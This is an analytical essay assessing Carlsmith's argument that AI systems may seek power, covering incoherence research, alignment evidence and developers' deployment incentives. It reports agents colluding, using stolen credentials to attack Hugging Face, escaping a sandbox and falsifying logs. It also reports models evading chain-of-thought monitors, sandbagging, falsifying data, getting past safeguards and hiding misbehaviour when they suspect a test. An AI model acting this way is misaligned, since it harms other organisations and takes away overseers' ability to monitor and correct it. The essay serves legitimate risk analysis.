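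Their argument starts from the way developers search for systems that succeed at their tasks, not from a utility function. Hard tasks contain obstacles, and the systems that succeed keep looking for ways around them. Training on such tasks therefore produces systems that behave as if they want things, whatever goes on inside them. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, which took a hacking test where a server had failed to start. It found a weakness in the testing set-up and used it to start the server in a way that gave it the answer.

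The rest of the book's argument concerns what such systems would want. Like Carlsmith, the book uses human evolution as an example of a search that produced goals it did not select for. A more capable agent has options that were not available during its training, so even preferences that fitted the training well can lead to very different outcomes. The book predicts AIs that do not hate people but have "weird, strange, alien preferences that they pursue to the point of human extinction" (quoted on the website Prometheus Root).

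In the ten-hour example, this amounts to saying that a capable AI will go all the way to ten. That claim replaces the part of the maximizer assumption that made errors look fatal, but even then not every small error is fatal. Suppose the AI fully maximizes √A + 0.9√B, so that it values B slightly less than people do. It puts about 5.5 hours into A and 4.5 into B, and people lose 0.14 per cent. If it maximizes A + 0.9B instead, it puts all ten hours into A, because every hour there is worth more to it. The same small error in the weights does far more harm in the second case because the AI no longer has diminishing returns. Omitting B altogether is harmful in both cases. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they expect AIs to leave out what people care about, but then they need evidence about which errors training produces, as well as evidence that capable systems push hard.

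According to a reply published in Lawfare, the book's thesis is unproven because it depends on three open questions: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The o1 example is also weaker than it looks, because the model got around an obstacle within one test and nothing in the episode suggests that it had a goal that outlasted the test.

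Carlsmith objects to a related idea, Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should stay safe even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. He doubts that there is generally a well-defined answer to what an arbitrarily capable version of an agent would do, such as an "omnipotent version of my mom's dog". He would rather ask how a system behaves after a particular process for improving it, for example retraining. If he is right, we can't show that an error in an AI's goal is fatal by imagining the AI pursuing that goal with unlimited power.

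### Do AI failures look like the pursuit of a wrong goal?

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) pointed out that fears about paperclip maximizers assume a superintelligent AI will also be "supercoherent", meaning that it narrowly pursues one goal. Humans are the smartest creatures on the planet, but he describes their behaviour as a hot mess of inconsistency and self-defeating choices. To test whether smarter agents are less coherent, he asked four people to list 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five others ranked the entities by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, including how well a single fixed utility function could explain their behaviour. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The survey recorded only a few people's impressions, so it is weak evidence about machines.

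Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, who include Sohl-Dickstein, measured something related in AI models. Most of the work took place in the summer of 2025 in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, so the models are no longer the most capable. They were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which has up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each model at least 30 times on each question and divided its error into two parts:

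Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if all of its error comes from variance.

Their tasks included multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, 500 programming problems, and questions on topics such as self-preservation. On all of these, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions could explain the longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were less consistent, although their accuracy was similar. Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions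 and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

The researchers also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimizer that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the right target sooner than they learned to approach it reliably.

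This does not show that power-seeking would be rare or aimless, because error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that does not come from squared bias. Suppose a good action scores 1 and a harmful one scores 0, and a model takes the same harmful action in 10 per cent of its runs. Its average score is 0.9, so its squared bias is 0.01, its total error is 0.1, and its error-incoherence is 90 per cent. If it takes the harmful action in one run out of a thousand, its error-incoherence is 99.9 per cent. A model that competently tried to seize power that rarely, in exactly the same way each time, would therefore count as almost entirely incoherent.

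In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM similarly complains that the technical definition has little to do with the ordinary meaning of "incoherent". He also argues that in most of the experiments larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones. One of the researchers agreed in a reply that the word had caused confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. In a revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the effect of model intelligence as inconsistent, and call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding.

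RobertM also criticises Hägele and colleagues' explanation of why optimizers should be rare. They say that systems that optimize a fixed objective make up a vanishing share of all dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time according to a rule. RobertM replies that systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, but training produces them. The explanation treats trained AIs as random draws, a mistake that also affected the theorems about utility functions. The more modest claim, that training a reliable optimizer takes considerable effort, still seems true. But AI companies are making that effort because customers want systems that can complete long tasks.

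The results also don't count against the argument from proxies. Hägele and colleagues distinguish between a model departing from its training objective and that objective departing from what developers wanted. They believe their tasks involved little of the second problem, but worry that it would dominate as models improve, because more capable models get closer to whatever objective they are trained on. They conclude that research on misspecified goals becomes relatively more important.

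### Unintended goals

The argument from selection depends least on maximization, because it concerns which objective a search finds, not how hard the system then pursues it. The system that looks for green arrows instead of exits goes wrong even if it simply walks towards arrows without maximizing anything. The simulated agents that starved among their trees were not maximizers either.

In the optimizer experiment, the larger networks learned the right target first, which shows that reliable pursuit can be harder to learn than a clear goal. This doesn't count against the argument, because the training data contained steps towards only one target. The networks had no second goal to confuse with it, as the arrow can be confused with the exit, so the experiment doesn't show which goal a network learns when two fit the data equally well.

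Without a maximizer, though, an unintended goal may be only one of many influences on a system's behaviour, and other habits may outweigh it when an opportunity to seek power comes up. Carlsmith sketches a version of his argument that avoids talk of planning and objectives. If a system brings about a certain kind of result in many complex circumstances, and we should expect this behaviour to extend to a new circumstance where seeking power would help, then we should expect it to seek power there. He says the case is weaker if training selected for getting the result without any observable power-seeking. Selection remains a good reason to expect some unintended goals, but whether those goals lead to power-seeking depends on how the system generalises.

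### Deception during testing

A system has a reason to deceive its testers about its aims if it cares about something that will happen after the test and understands that the test result affects that outcome. Neither condition requires a utility function. Suppose a planner wants an electrical grid to favour town A next winter, and accepts any plan with at least a 50 per cent chance of success. If it reveals this aim during testing, engineers will correct the aim and the chance will be close to zero. If it hides the aim until deployment, the chance might be 80 per cent. That is above its threshold, so the planner hides the aim without looking for a better plan.

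A maximizer can also lack this reason. If a system maximizes its score on the current test and cares about nothing later, it may cheat on the test, but it gains nothing from being deployed. In an experiment that Carlsmith cites, programs that had learned to bargain pretended to want an item that was worthless to them so that they could concede it later. Their goal ended with the negotiation, so their deception did too. Developers therefore have to worry about how far ahead a system's goals reach. Short-term goals would help even if the system pursued them without limit.

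Inconsistency would make long deceptions harder to sustain. If a system gives itself away at random in 1 per cent of tests, it has less than a 1 per cent chance of getting through 500 independent tests without a slip. But the testers have to recognise the slip, and one strange answer is easy to dismiss in a model that often makes scattered mistakes.

We can learn little from the hot mess experiments about whether AI systems that hide their aims will exist. Hägele and colleagues can measure bias only where they know the right answer, and they acknowledge that this limits what they can say about hidden objectives. RobertM objects that they basically assume such systems away. A system that hid its aims perfectly would also give the right answers during testing, so there would be no error to divide into bias and variance. The argument from deception still holds without a maximizer, provided training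 produces goals that extend beyond the test.

### Errors that cannot be undone

Carlsmith compared an irreversible error to an escaped virus, which has no goals, so the argument doesn't need a maximizer or even a planner. Inconsistency in an AI system may make some of these errors more likely. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging o4-mini's answers to a question reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers, to about one thirty-second of the original with 32 answers. An AI acting in the world usually can't do this, because it can't take an action back and try again. Variance also tends to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it.

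But these errors may not be the ones Carlsmith has in mind. Hägele and colleagues imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry, and lets the reactor melt down. Under Carlsmith's definitions, this accident isn't misaligned behaviour, because the AI's objective was fine, so it isn't the kind of failure his difficulty premise describes. The harm would also be limited, like that of a plane crash.

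An error is irreversible in Carlsmith's sense only if the system keeps gaining power or resists people's attempts to stop it. Either one requires some consistency, but much less than a maximizer has. A system that copied itself to other computers whenever more copies would help with its current task could become very hard to remove, even if the copies disagreed about almost everything else.

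## How hard has alignment proved in trained models?

If Carlsmith's arguments for the difficulty premise are correct, ordinary training should sometimes produce objectives that nobody intended. Some of those objectives should survive attempts to remove them, developers' tests should miss some of what survives, and the problem should grow as systems become more capable. Researchers and AI companies now have results on all four predictions.

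Even if every result supported Carlsmith, the results would show only that alignment is hard. His premise compares how hard it is to build aligned systems with how hard it is to build misaligned ones that are still attractive to deploy. Most experiments measure how often a model misbehaves, which bears on how hard alignment is on its own. Few measure what a developer gives up by correcting the model, which the comparison requires.

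### The record in 2023

Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, reviewed the literature, interviewed six AI researchers who work on existential risk, and built a database of empirical examples. She interviewed no sceptics, which should have biased the review towards concern, but she judged the evidence for misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive".

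She found strong evidence that systems learn to satisfy a proxy objective without doing what their designers wanted. Most of the clear examples came from toy settings, like the boat race in which an AI drove in circles. One came from American hospitals, where a screening system deployed in 2019 used the cost of patients' care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients had less access to care, so less was spent on them, and the system rated them as less sick than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses. The system did no planning, so it was not an APS system, but it shows that people can mistake a system built on a flawed proxy for a working product.

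Evidence that systems learn the wrong goal even when they are scored correctly was weaker. All of Hadshar's examples were demonstrations, some of them crude. In one, researchers trained an agent only on mazes with cheese in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Researchers could see only the agent's behaviour, so they could not tell whether it had learned a goal or just a habit. Hadshar also points out that a wrong goal often makes a system worse at its job. For example, a program that learned to call tumours malignant when the picture contained a ruler failed on more varied pictures. Developers are unlikely to deploy systems like that, which weakens the difficulty premise.

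Hadshar knew of no convincing case of an AI system seeking power in the real world. Language models had said that they wanted resources or did not want to be shut down, but she notes that they may only have been imitating their training text. Several of her interviewees thought that existing systems were not capable or goal-directed enough to seek power. Jacob Hilton, for example, said that an AI that takes over the world to fetch a coffee would be making an error at a very high level of abstraction, and that no system could yet reason at that level. If they are right, we would expect to see no convincing cases yet whether or not the problem is real, so results from more capable planners matter much more.

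### Unintended behaviour in more capable systems

Some of the newer evidence comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller, specialised set of data. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misaligned on unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the effect as broad but uneven, and much stronger on some questions than on others. They varied the learning schedule for one narrow task to see whether a model could learn it equally well without becoming misaligned elsewhere. Among the runs that learned the task well, they found none that stayed better aligned while fitting the training data as closely. They also found that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards,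 so the outcome depends partly on what the model already contained.

These results support the prediction that training can change a model in ways its developers did not intend. They are less informative about ordinary training, because researchers usually produce the effect with data they chose for its flaws, such as insecure code. They are also not relevant to the comparison, since a developer who knows some data is bad can leave it out.

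In July 2026, some AI agents that OpenAI was running on a benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on the benchmark, ExploitGym, in which an AI has to break into a target program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible because the target cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records, including their chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives their account.

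OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Many agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags, which gave each of them the right answer. But they wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their records to check that they had used the specified flaw, so they kept looking for a way to fool it. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. The next day, hundreds of agents uploaded malicious datasets to find out how the scorer worked, and one agent ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents took part, and METR reports that they realised the attack was unethical and outside their task.

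Hadshar could not find a real-world example of misaligned power-seeking, and this comes close to one. The agents also broke into a sandbox that a customer had rented from a cloud provider, and by 13 July they had administrator credentials for the repository. They understood the rules and had the skill to follow them, so the fault seems to lie in what they were pursuing. METR used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labelled 97 as seeking information about the scorer or access to it, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. METR did not check these labels in detail. If they are roughly right, the agents sought access to other people's computers as a means to a better score, as the instrumental convergence hypothesis predicts.

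The agents did not pursue everything on Bostrom's list. Many risked or ended their own runs to collect information for the others. Some believed they could no longer pass, so they had little to lose, but others still had a large budget left and gave way to pressure from the group. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they followed each other's requests. If so, a habit OpenAI wanted had spread to a situation where it was harmful.

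The incident also weakens the hope that short-term goals will keep a system from behaving dangerously. Each agent was trying to pass a single test, and this led to an intrusion at another company. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Its report is therefore strong evidence that a developer can produce power-seeking by accident, but it does not show how hard that behaviour would be to remove.

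This case covers only the misaligned side of the comparison. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use, although OpenAI had switched off Sol's cybersecurity filters for the benchmark. Sol was thus attractive enough to deploy, yet sought power in an unintended way under some conditions.

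### Can developers train it out?

OpenAI released Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the two models on alignment tests, mostly run without the additional safeguards that protect ordinary users.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to get round a blocked command | 5% | 0% |
| Works round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
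| Attacks an off-limits target during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Causes a misaligned outcome in office tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Causes one when it also has rules on asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Receives a serious misalignment flag in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

For the hacking test, OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym problems and planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, where it would be easier to reach. Astra never attacked the planted flag, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3 per cent of runs. For the replayed tasks, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past use of Codex, its coding agent. It removed the last turn of each conversation, had each model write a new one, and used another AI to simulate the tools. A monitor then looked for misaligned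 behaviour and graded its severity from 0 to 4. The table's figures are for severity 3 or above, which covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to.

OpenAI built the tests with blocked commands and warnings after it had finished training Astra. It developed the hacking test in response to the July incident, but says it did not build matching training tasks with planted flags. It did penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. Some of what Astra learned there seems to have carried over to new situations, as Garfinkel expected would happen with consistent feedback.

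The improvement is uneven, however. Three behaviours disappeared from OpenAI's results, but the tests for two of them closely resembled the July incident. In tests closer to everyday work, misbehaviour became rarer but did not stop. Astra received 34 serious flags in the replayed tasks, or about one in every 1,600 tasks. In one case, while investigating duplicate notifications, it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read messages without asking. In another, it rewrote a deployment script to get past a safeguard. Flags for credential searches were more frequent than with Sol, although most other categories improved. Carlsmith's practical standard allows no power-seeking at all, and at this rate 10,000 tasks would produce about six serious flags. But most of this behaviour is overreach in the course of a task, and neither model received a severity 4 flag, which would mean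 that the monitor had detected a broader misaligned plan.

The comparison between Sol and Astra is mild evidence against the premise that alignment is difficult. Astra is both more capable and better behaved than Sol, so OpenAI did not have to sacrifice overall capability to improve behaviour. We would still need to know how much work the improvement took, and how much more it would take to remove the remaining failures.

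Chen, Wen and Kirchner come closer to measuring that cost in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents propose training methods and data to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception, excessive agreement with the user, and compliance with requests designed to get past a model's restrictions. The agents had to largely preserve the model's general capability. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme hosted the work, reports that its model Claude found successful fixes for all ten without degrading capabilities.

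On deception, the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original safety score and a perfect one, and human researchers closed 20 per cent. If a model started at 60 out of 100, for example, the automated method would raise its score to 94 and the human one to 68. The best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had not seen, in simulated adversarial conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than those they had practised on.

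This is the most favourable recent result for alignment. It bears on absolute difficulty because AI agents found the fixes, and on the comparison because the corrected models kept their abilities. Failures that a benchmark can measure appear fairly easy to remove with little loss of ability. But Carlsmith worries about a system that behaves well on the available measurements and seeks power later, and the agents could not tell from a benchmark score whether they had fixed it.

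*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that success on measurable problems may not extend to research that people find hard to check. Training would tend to leave the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to catch, and these may not resemble human mistakes. Some solutions may rest on arguments that people cannot evaluate. Copies of a model share weights and training, so they are likely to make the same errors. Three independent reviewers who each miss a flaw 20 per cent of the time would all miss it 0.8 per cent of the time, but three copies that always miss the same flaws would all miss it 20 per cent of the time.

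In an earlier Anthropic experiment, automated researchers worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They did well when the experimenters could grade the outcome, but they also gamed the grading in ways the experimenters had not anticipated. Anthropic concludes that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. If that is right, the remaining difficulty depends largely on how much the evaluations miss.

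### What the tests can miss

The agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to deceive a scorer, and some of them learned to falsify their own records by appearing to run one command while running another. About 7 per cent of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined contained at least one such false entry. The false entries it found were small and obvious tests of the technique, and in the cases it saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, not a human. The agents also wrote their plans openly in their chains of thought.

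Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (word fragments), so METR's team relied on copies of Sol, an AI model that had taken part in the attack, to analyse them. METR did not notice Sol lying in its analysis, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. Investigators of larger incidents will probably depend on AI even more, and will need some independent reason to trust it.

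Astra's chain of thought gives developers weaker evidence that the model is aligned than Sol's did. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to deliberately do badly on an evaluation, Astra could do so without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. Most of these tests told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it is inclined to. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside unrelated text.

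A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra expressed this suspicion in 9.6 per cent of cases and Sol in 2.8 per cent. When OpenAI removed every task where either model did so, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer severity 3 flags than Sol. This counts against the idea that Astra behaves better only because it recognises tests, but the check covers only suspicions that a model writes down.

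OpenAI also published results from two outside groups. One of them, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, gave the models a simulated research task about AI welfare. Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000, a drop by a factor of about 200. After some of its falsifications, Astra repeated false claims to a human or withheld a correction. When the instructions explained the harm that false data would cause, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs.

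Apollo had three days to test Astra, and in about half of the samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra said that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo therefore does not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Even if we ignore test awareness, 20,000 runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about one in 6,700, with 95 per cent confidence.

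The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated difficult hacking tasks in which Astra appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra sometimes attacked open-source software projects unrelated to its assignment. It created fake identities and made legitimate contributions so that developers would trust it and accept its malicious code. Astra behaved this way in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly. In a separate test, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research.

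Astra showed no sign of this behaviour in OpenAI's own hacking test, where it never attacked the off-limits target. One possible explanation is that Astra learned to avoid certain kinds of misconduct without learning to respect the limits of its task in general.

AISI's result is also hard to interpret, because Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes noticed errors in the simulation. If it attacked only when it correctly concluded that no real project was at risk, the test is much weaker evidence about what it would do in reality. But in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of a real environment were simulated and then acted outside their task. A model that suspects a test can therefore look more dangerous than it is, or do real damage by mistake.

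Problems of this kind make alignment harder in absolute terms, because a developer cannot remove a fault without detecting it. They also make alignment harder relative to building an attractive product, because a developer who wants only the product can stop once it performs well and passes the usual tests, while one who wants an aligned system has to find out why it passes.

### Does the problem grow with capability?

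In 2023 there was some evidence that misalignment gets worse as models become more capable. Hadshar cites one study in which larger language models, and models with more training on human feedback, were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear and to express a desire for power. She also cites a study in which more capable agents strayed further from the intended goal when the researchers had specified it badly. The change was sometimes sudden, which would make it hard to predict.

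Later models do not fit a simple version of this trend. Anthropic reports that its Claude Sonnet 5 is better aligned than Sonnet 4.6 on most measures, but worse aligned than recent models from its more capable Opus and Mythos lines. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 was roughly as well aligned as Opus 4.8, slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview, and better aligned than every other earlier Claude model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. These assessments, all by the developer, show no sign that models misbehave more often as they become more capable.

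They also do not show that capability makes alignment easier. Companies improve their alignment methods from one model to the next, so a comparison between models mixes the effects of capability and of more or better alignment work. An experiment that varies capability and keeps the training goal fixed, like the one with badly specified goals, better tests whether the problem grows with capability. The record of released models is better evidence of whether developers have kept up, and so far they have on most of the behaviour they can measure.

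Anthropic still thinks the risk from misalignment has risen. *Section 4a*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes the company as saying the model was the best-aligned it had released and probably also the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Misbehaviour is rarer, but a more capable model can do more harm. If a new model misbehaved half as often as its predecessor but did ten times the damage each time, the expected harm would be five times as large.

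*Claude Opus 4.8*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic describing the risk from that model as very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview. Thezvi argues that alignment techniques are improving more slowly than capabilities, so the risk will probably keep rising. He may be right, but rising risk is not direct evidence that alignment is difficult. Expected harm can rise because each failure does more damage, even if failures are no harder to prevent than before.

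Monitoring provides clearer evidence of a growing difficulty. OpenAI found that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened in the same way with earlier models. The increase was correlated with a growing ability to do tasks without writing out any reasoning. OpenAI cites AISI evaluations suggesting that the length of task Astra can complete this way may have increased about tenfold. OpenAI is fairly confident that its training did not significantly reward or penalise the chain of thought directly. If so, the model became harder to read as a side effect of training that made it more capable, and developers can make an attractive product without reversing that. OpenAI is working on ways to reverse it, and how hard this proves will be direct evidence on the comparison.

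### How easy are misaligned systems to build?

Alignment research mostly measures how hard it is to make models better, but the premise also depends on how easy it is to build a misaligned system that people would want. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its prior expectations about sabotage partly on the difficulty of producing research models that are coherently or subtly misaligned. If researchers who try to build such a system find it hard, then it may not be the easier one to build in Carlsmith's comparison. The report also finds no dangerous coherent misaligned goals in Anthropic's models, only limited misalignment that depends on context.

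The agents in the July incident showed misalignment even though OpenAI had not been trying to produce it. METR understood that the main model had not been made to demonstrate dangerous behaviour. The agents' misalignment was also less subtle. They broke rules they understood in order to pass a test, and they did not hide their reasoning.

How well the evidence supports the premise therefore depends on which kind of misalignment it needs. Ordinary training can produce capable models that sometimes exceed their authority to finish a task, and developers have made this much rarer without eliminating it. A system with this kind of misalignment is easy to build, and one that never fails in practice would clearly take much more work. A system that hides a long-term aim behind good behaviour would be much more dangerous, but there is no confirmed example of one arising by accident, and we cannot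 tell from the experiments how hard it would be to build such a system or rule one out.

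## Would developers deploy misaligned systems anyway?

Even if aligned APS systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that are attractive to deploy, people may avoid harm by declining to use what they cannot make safe. Carlsmith observes that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stay in the air, we would not expect constant crashes, because people would stop flying after some early accidents. Similarly, he expects self-driving cars to be quite safe by the time they are common, and maybe too safe, since they could have replaced less safe human drivers earlier.

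Failures also cost companies money. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes led to an estimated $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. In extreme cases a failure could endanger the developers themselves, so anyone who creates a doomsday virus has a strong reason to prevent its release. A developer who knew that a system would seize power if it got the chance would likewise seem to have every reason to keep it switched off. Carlsmith therefore has to explain separately why people would deploy such systems, and he looks to the beliefs and incentives of the people who make that decision.

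### Incentives, attractiveness and harm

Three of his claims are easy to confuse. Premise 2 is that people will have strong incentives to build and deploy APS systems of some kind. This could be true even if every developer released only aligned ones. The phrase "superficially attractive to deploy" in premise 3 concerns whether misaligned systems in particular can look good enough for somebody to want them. Premise 4 is a prediction that people will deploy some of these misaligned systems and that more than a trillion dollars of damage will follow.

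OpenAI's plans for GPT-6.1 Astra show how the first claim can hold without the others. The company had strong commercial reasons to sell a successor to GPT-6 Astra and planned a public release for October 2026. In September it shelved the release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Reuters story headed *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Despite the incentive, the model no longer looked attractive enough to release after testing. GPT-5.6 Sol did look attractive enough, and the public was already using it when copies of it joined the attack on Hugging Face, but the damage was far below a trillion dollars. Evidence that AI is lucrative supports premise 2 but does not settle the rest of the deployment argument.

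### Who pays when a release goes wrong

Carlsmith divides a deployment decision into what the decision-makers believe about the system's alignment and how they weigh the costs and benefits of deploying it if it is aligned or misaligned. Reasons to deploy include profit, prestige, national power, cures for diseases and the wish to get ahead of a competitor. Some of these benefits arrive even if the system is misaligned, because a company can earn money from it before it misbehaves. Legal costs, lost customers, personal danger and concern for other people are reasons to hold back.

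A developer with accurate beliefs can still make a choice that is bad for everyone else. Carlsmith compares the problem to climate change, where emitters do not bear the full social cost of their emissions. Suppose that a release is worth $20 billion to a developer and carries a 2 per cent chance of a $2 trillion loss, of which the developer can bear only $100 billion. The developer's expected loss is $2 billion, so it gains by releasing, even though the total expected loss is $40 billion.

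| | Developer | World |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the release to the developer | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Loss if it goes wrong | $100 billion | $2 trillion |
| Expected loss at a 2% risk | $2 billion | $40 billion |
| Expected balance | +$18 billion | −$20 billion |
| Risk at which the release stops being worthwhile | 20% | 1% |

The developer expects to lose $2 billion and gain $20 billion, so it releases the system, even though the expected loss to the world is $40 billion. On these figures, release is worthwhile for the developer but not for the world at any risk between 1 and 20 per cent. Full legal liability would not solve this, because a company that owes $2 trillion and has $100 billion can pay only $100 billion.

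The example leaves out what users gain. If the system were worth $30 billion more to them than they paid for it, the world's expected loss of $20 billion would become an expected gain of $10 billion. The example also leaves out deaths, and it treats the 2 per cent risk as known, although the people deciding might sincerely believe it is 0.2 per cent.

Managers may also care about other people or fear for themselves. Carlsmith accepts that a severe failure could harm decision-makers quickly, whereas climate change harms emitters little and much later. But a single release may barely raise the chance of such a disaster, and small risks accumulate. Fifty independent releases, each with a 2 per cent risk of disaster, have a 64 per cent chance of causing at least one. Carlsmith also points out that many people have knowingly risked death for power, military victory, an ideology or a scientific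 discovery.

### Competition and the number of developers

Suppose five developers face the choice in the example, and each independently holds back with probability 0.9. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one releases the system is 41 per cent. With twenty developers, it is 88 per cent. But real developers' choices are not independent, because they read the same research and may face the same laws, and one public disaster could frighten all of them. If their choices always matched, the chance of a release would be 10 per cent, however many developers there were.

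The developer that goes ahead is also unlikely to be typical. If all five estimate the risk with some error, the one with the lowest estimate is the most likely to release, and it may well have underestimated the danger. Carlsmith compares this to the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder in an auction tends to be someone who has overvalued the item.

Competition can also make each developer less cautious. Time spent on alignment slows work on making systems more capable. A company that would take this time if its lead were secure may accept more risk to stay ahead, and its rivals may then accept more risk to catch up. Companies that invest least in alignment may also advance fastest, so the least careful developers could end up with the most powerful systems.

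Carlsmith doesn't think these arguments show that a race to the bottom will happen. Drug companies compete fiercely and gain a lot from being first, yet regulation, liability and market forces seem to keep their safety standards reasonably high. He regards the strength of such pressures in AI as an empirical question.

### What is the alignment tax worth to a developer?

Suppose the developer in the example could reduce the risk of its release from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent by doing more alignment work. This would lower its own expected loss by $1.8 billion and the world's by $36 billion. If the developer considered only its own losses and gains, it would do the work only if it cost no more than $1.8 billion. It would therefore not pay an alignment tax of $10 billion, even though the world would be much better off if it did.

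Premise 4 therefore depends on how hard alignment is. If the tax is a few million dollars, even a selfish developer that understands the risk will pay it, so the harm has to come from somebody who is mistaken or reckless. If it is many billions, an ordinary company can cause the harm by following its incentives.

Some alignment work pays for itself. Carlsmith mentions GPT-3, an early language model that seemed to have useful medical knowledge that was hard to elicit, partly because its developers had trained it to predict text and not to help people. Making such a model follow instructions produces a better product. Customers have much less reason to pay for good behaviour that they can't observe, such as what the model would do if it had a real chance to gain power. AI agents could correct ten kinds of measurable fault without reducing a model's abilities, which suggests that developers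 sacrifice little ability by fixing visible faults, but this is weak evidence about hidden ones.

### Useful systems that are not aligned

Carlsmith sees the key risk in systems that perform very well in tests but would seek power in circumstances the tests did not cover. He asks us to imagine that scientists breed chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and keep them in a laboratory, where they work for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees can and will design vaccines, clean energy technology and military strategies for the right rewards. But they do not care about helping people, and would take power if that got them more food and entertainment.

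Carlsmith thinks people could deploy APS systems even if they strongly suspected that the systems would seek power in some realistic circumstances. He compares this to using highly intelligent chimpanzees to design a vaccine during a pandemic. The pressure to use them would be intense, and politicians and companies that refused their advice would lose to those who took it. The chimpanzees might cooperate sincerely at first, then come across opportunities that made taking power worthwhile as people used them in more ways.

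The comparison shows how people can set caution aside for something useful, but it assumes that the chimpanzees would take power if they could. The premise that alignment is difficult was meant to settle whether useful AI systems will have similar motives. A developer who could easily give the chimpanzees a real aversion to taking power would have little reason not to.

Deception by a system that wants to be deployed would affect the developer's beliefs, the other part of the deployment decision. Carlsmith expects developers to see crude deception first, like the lies children tell, and thinks they may learn to catch it. But he warns that catching children's lies does not prepare anyone to catch the lies of adults much cleverer than themselves.

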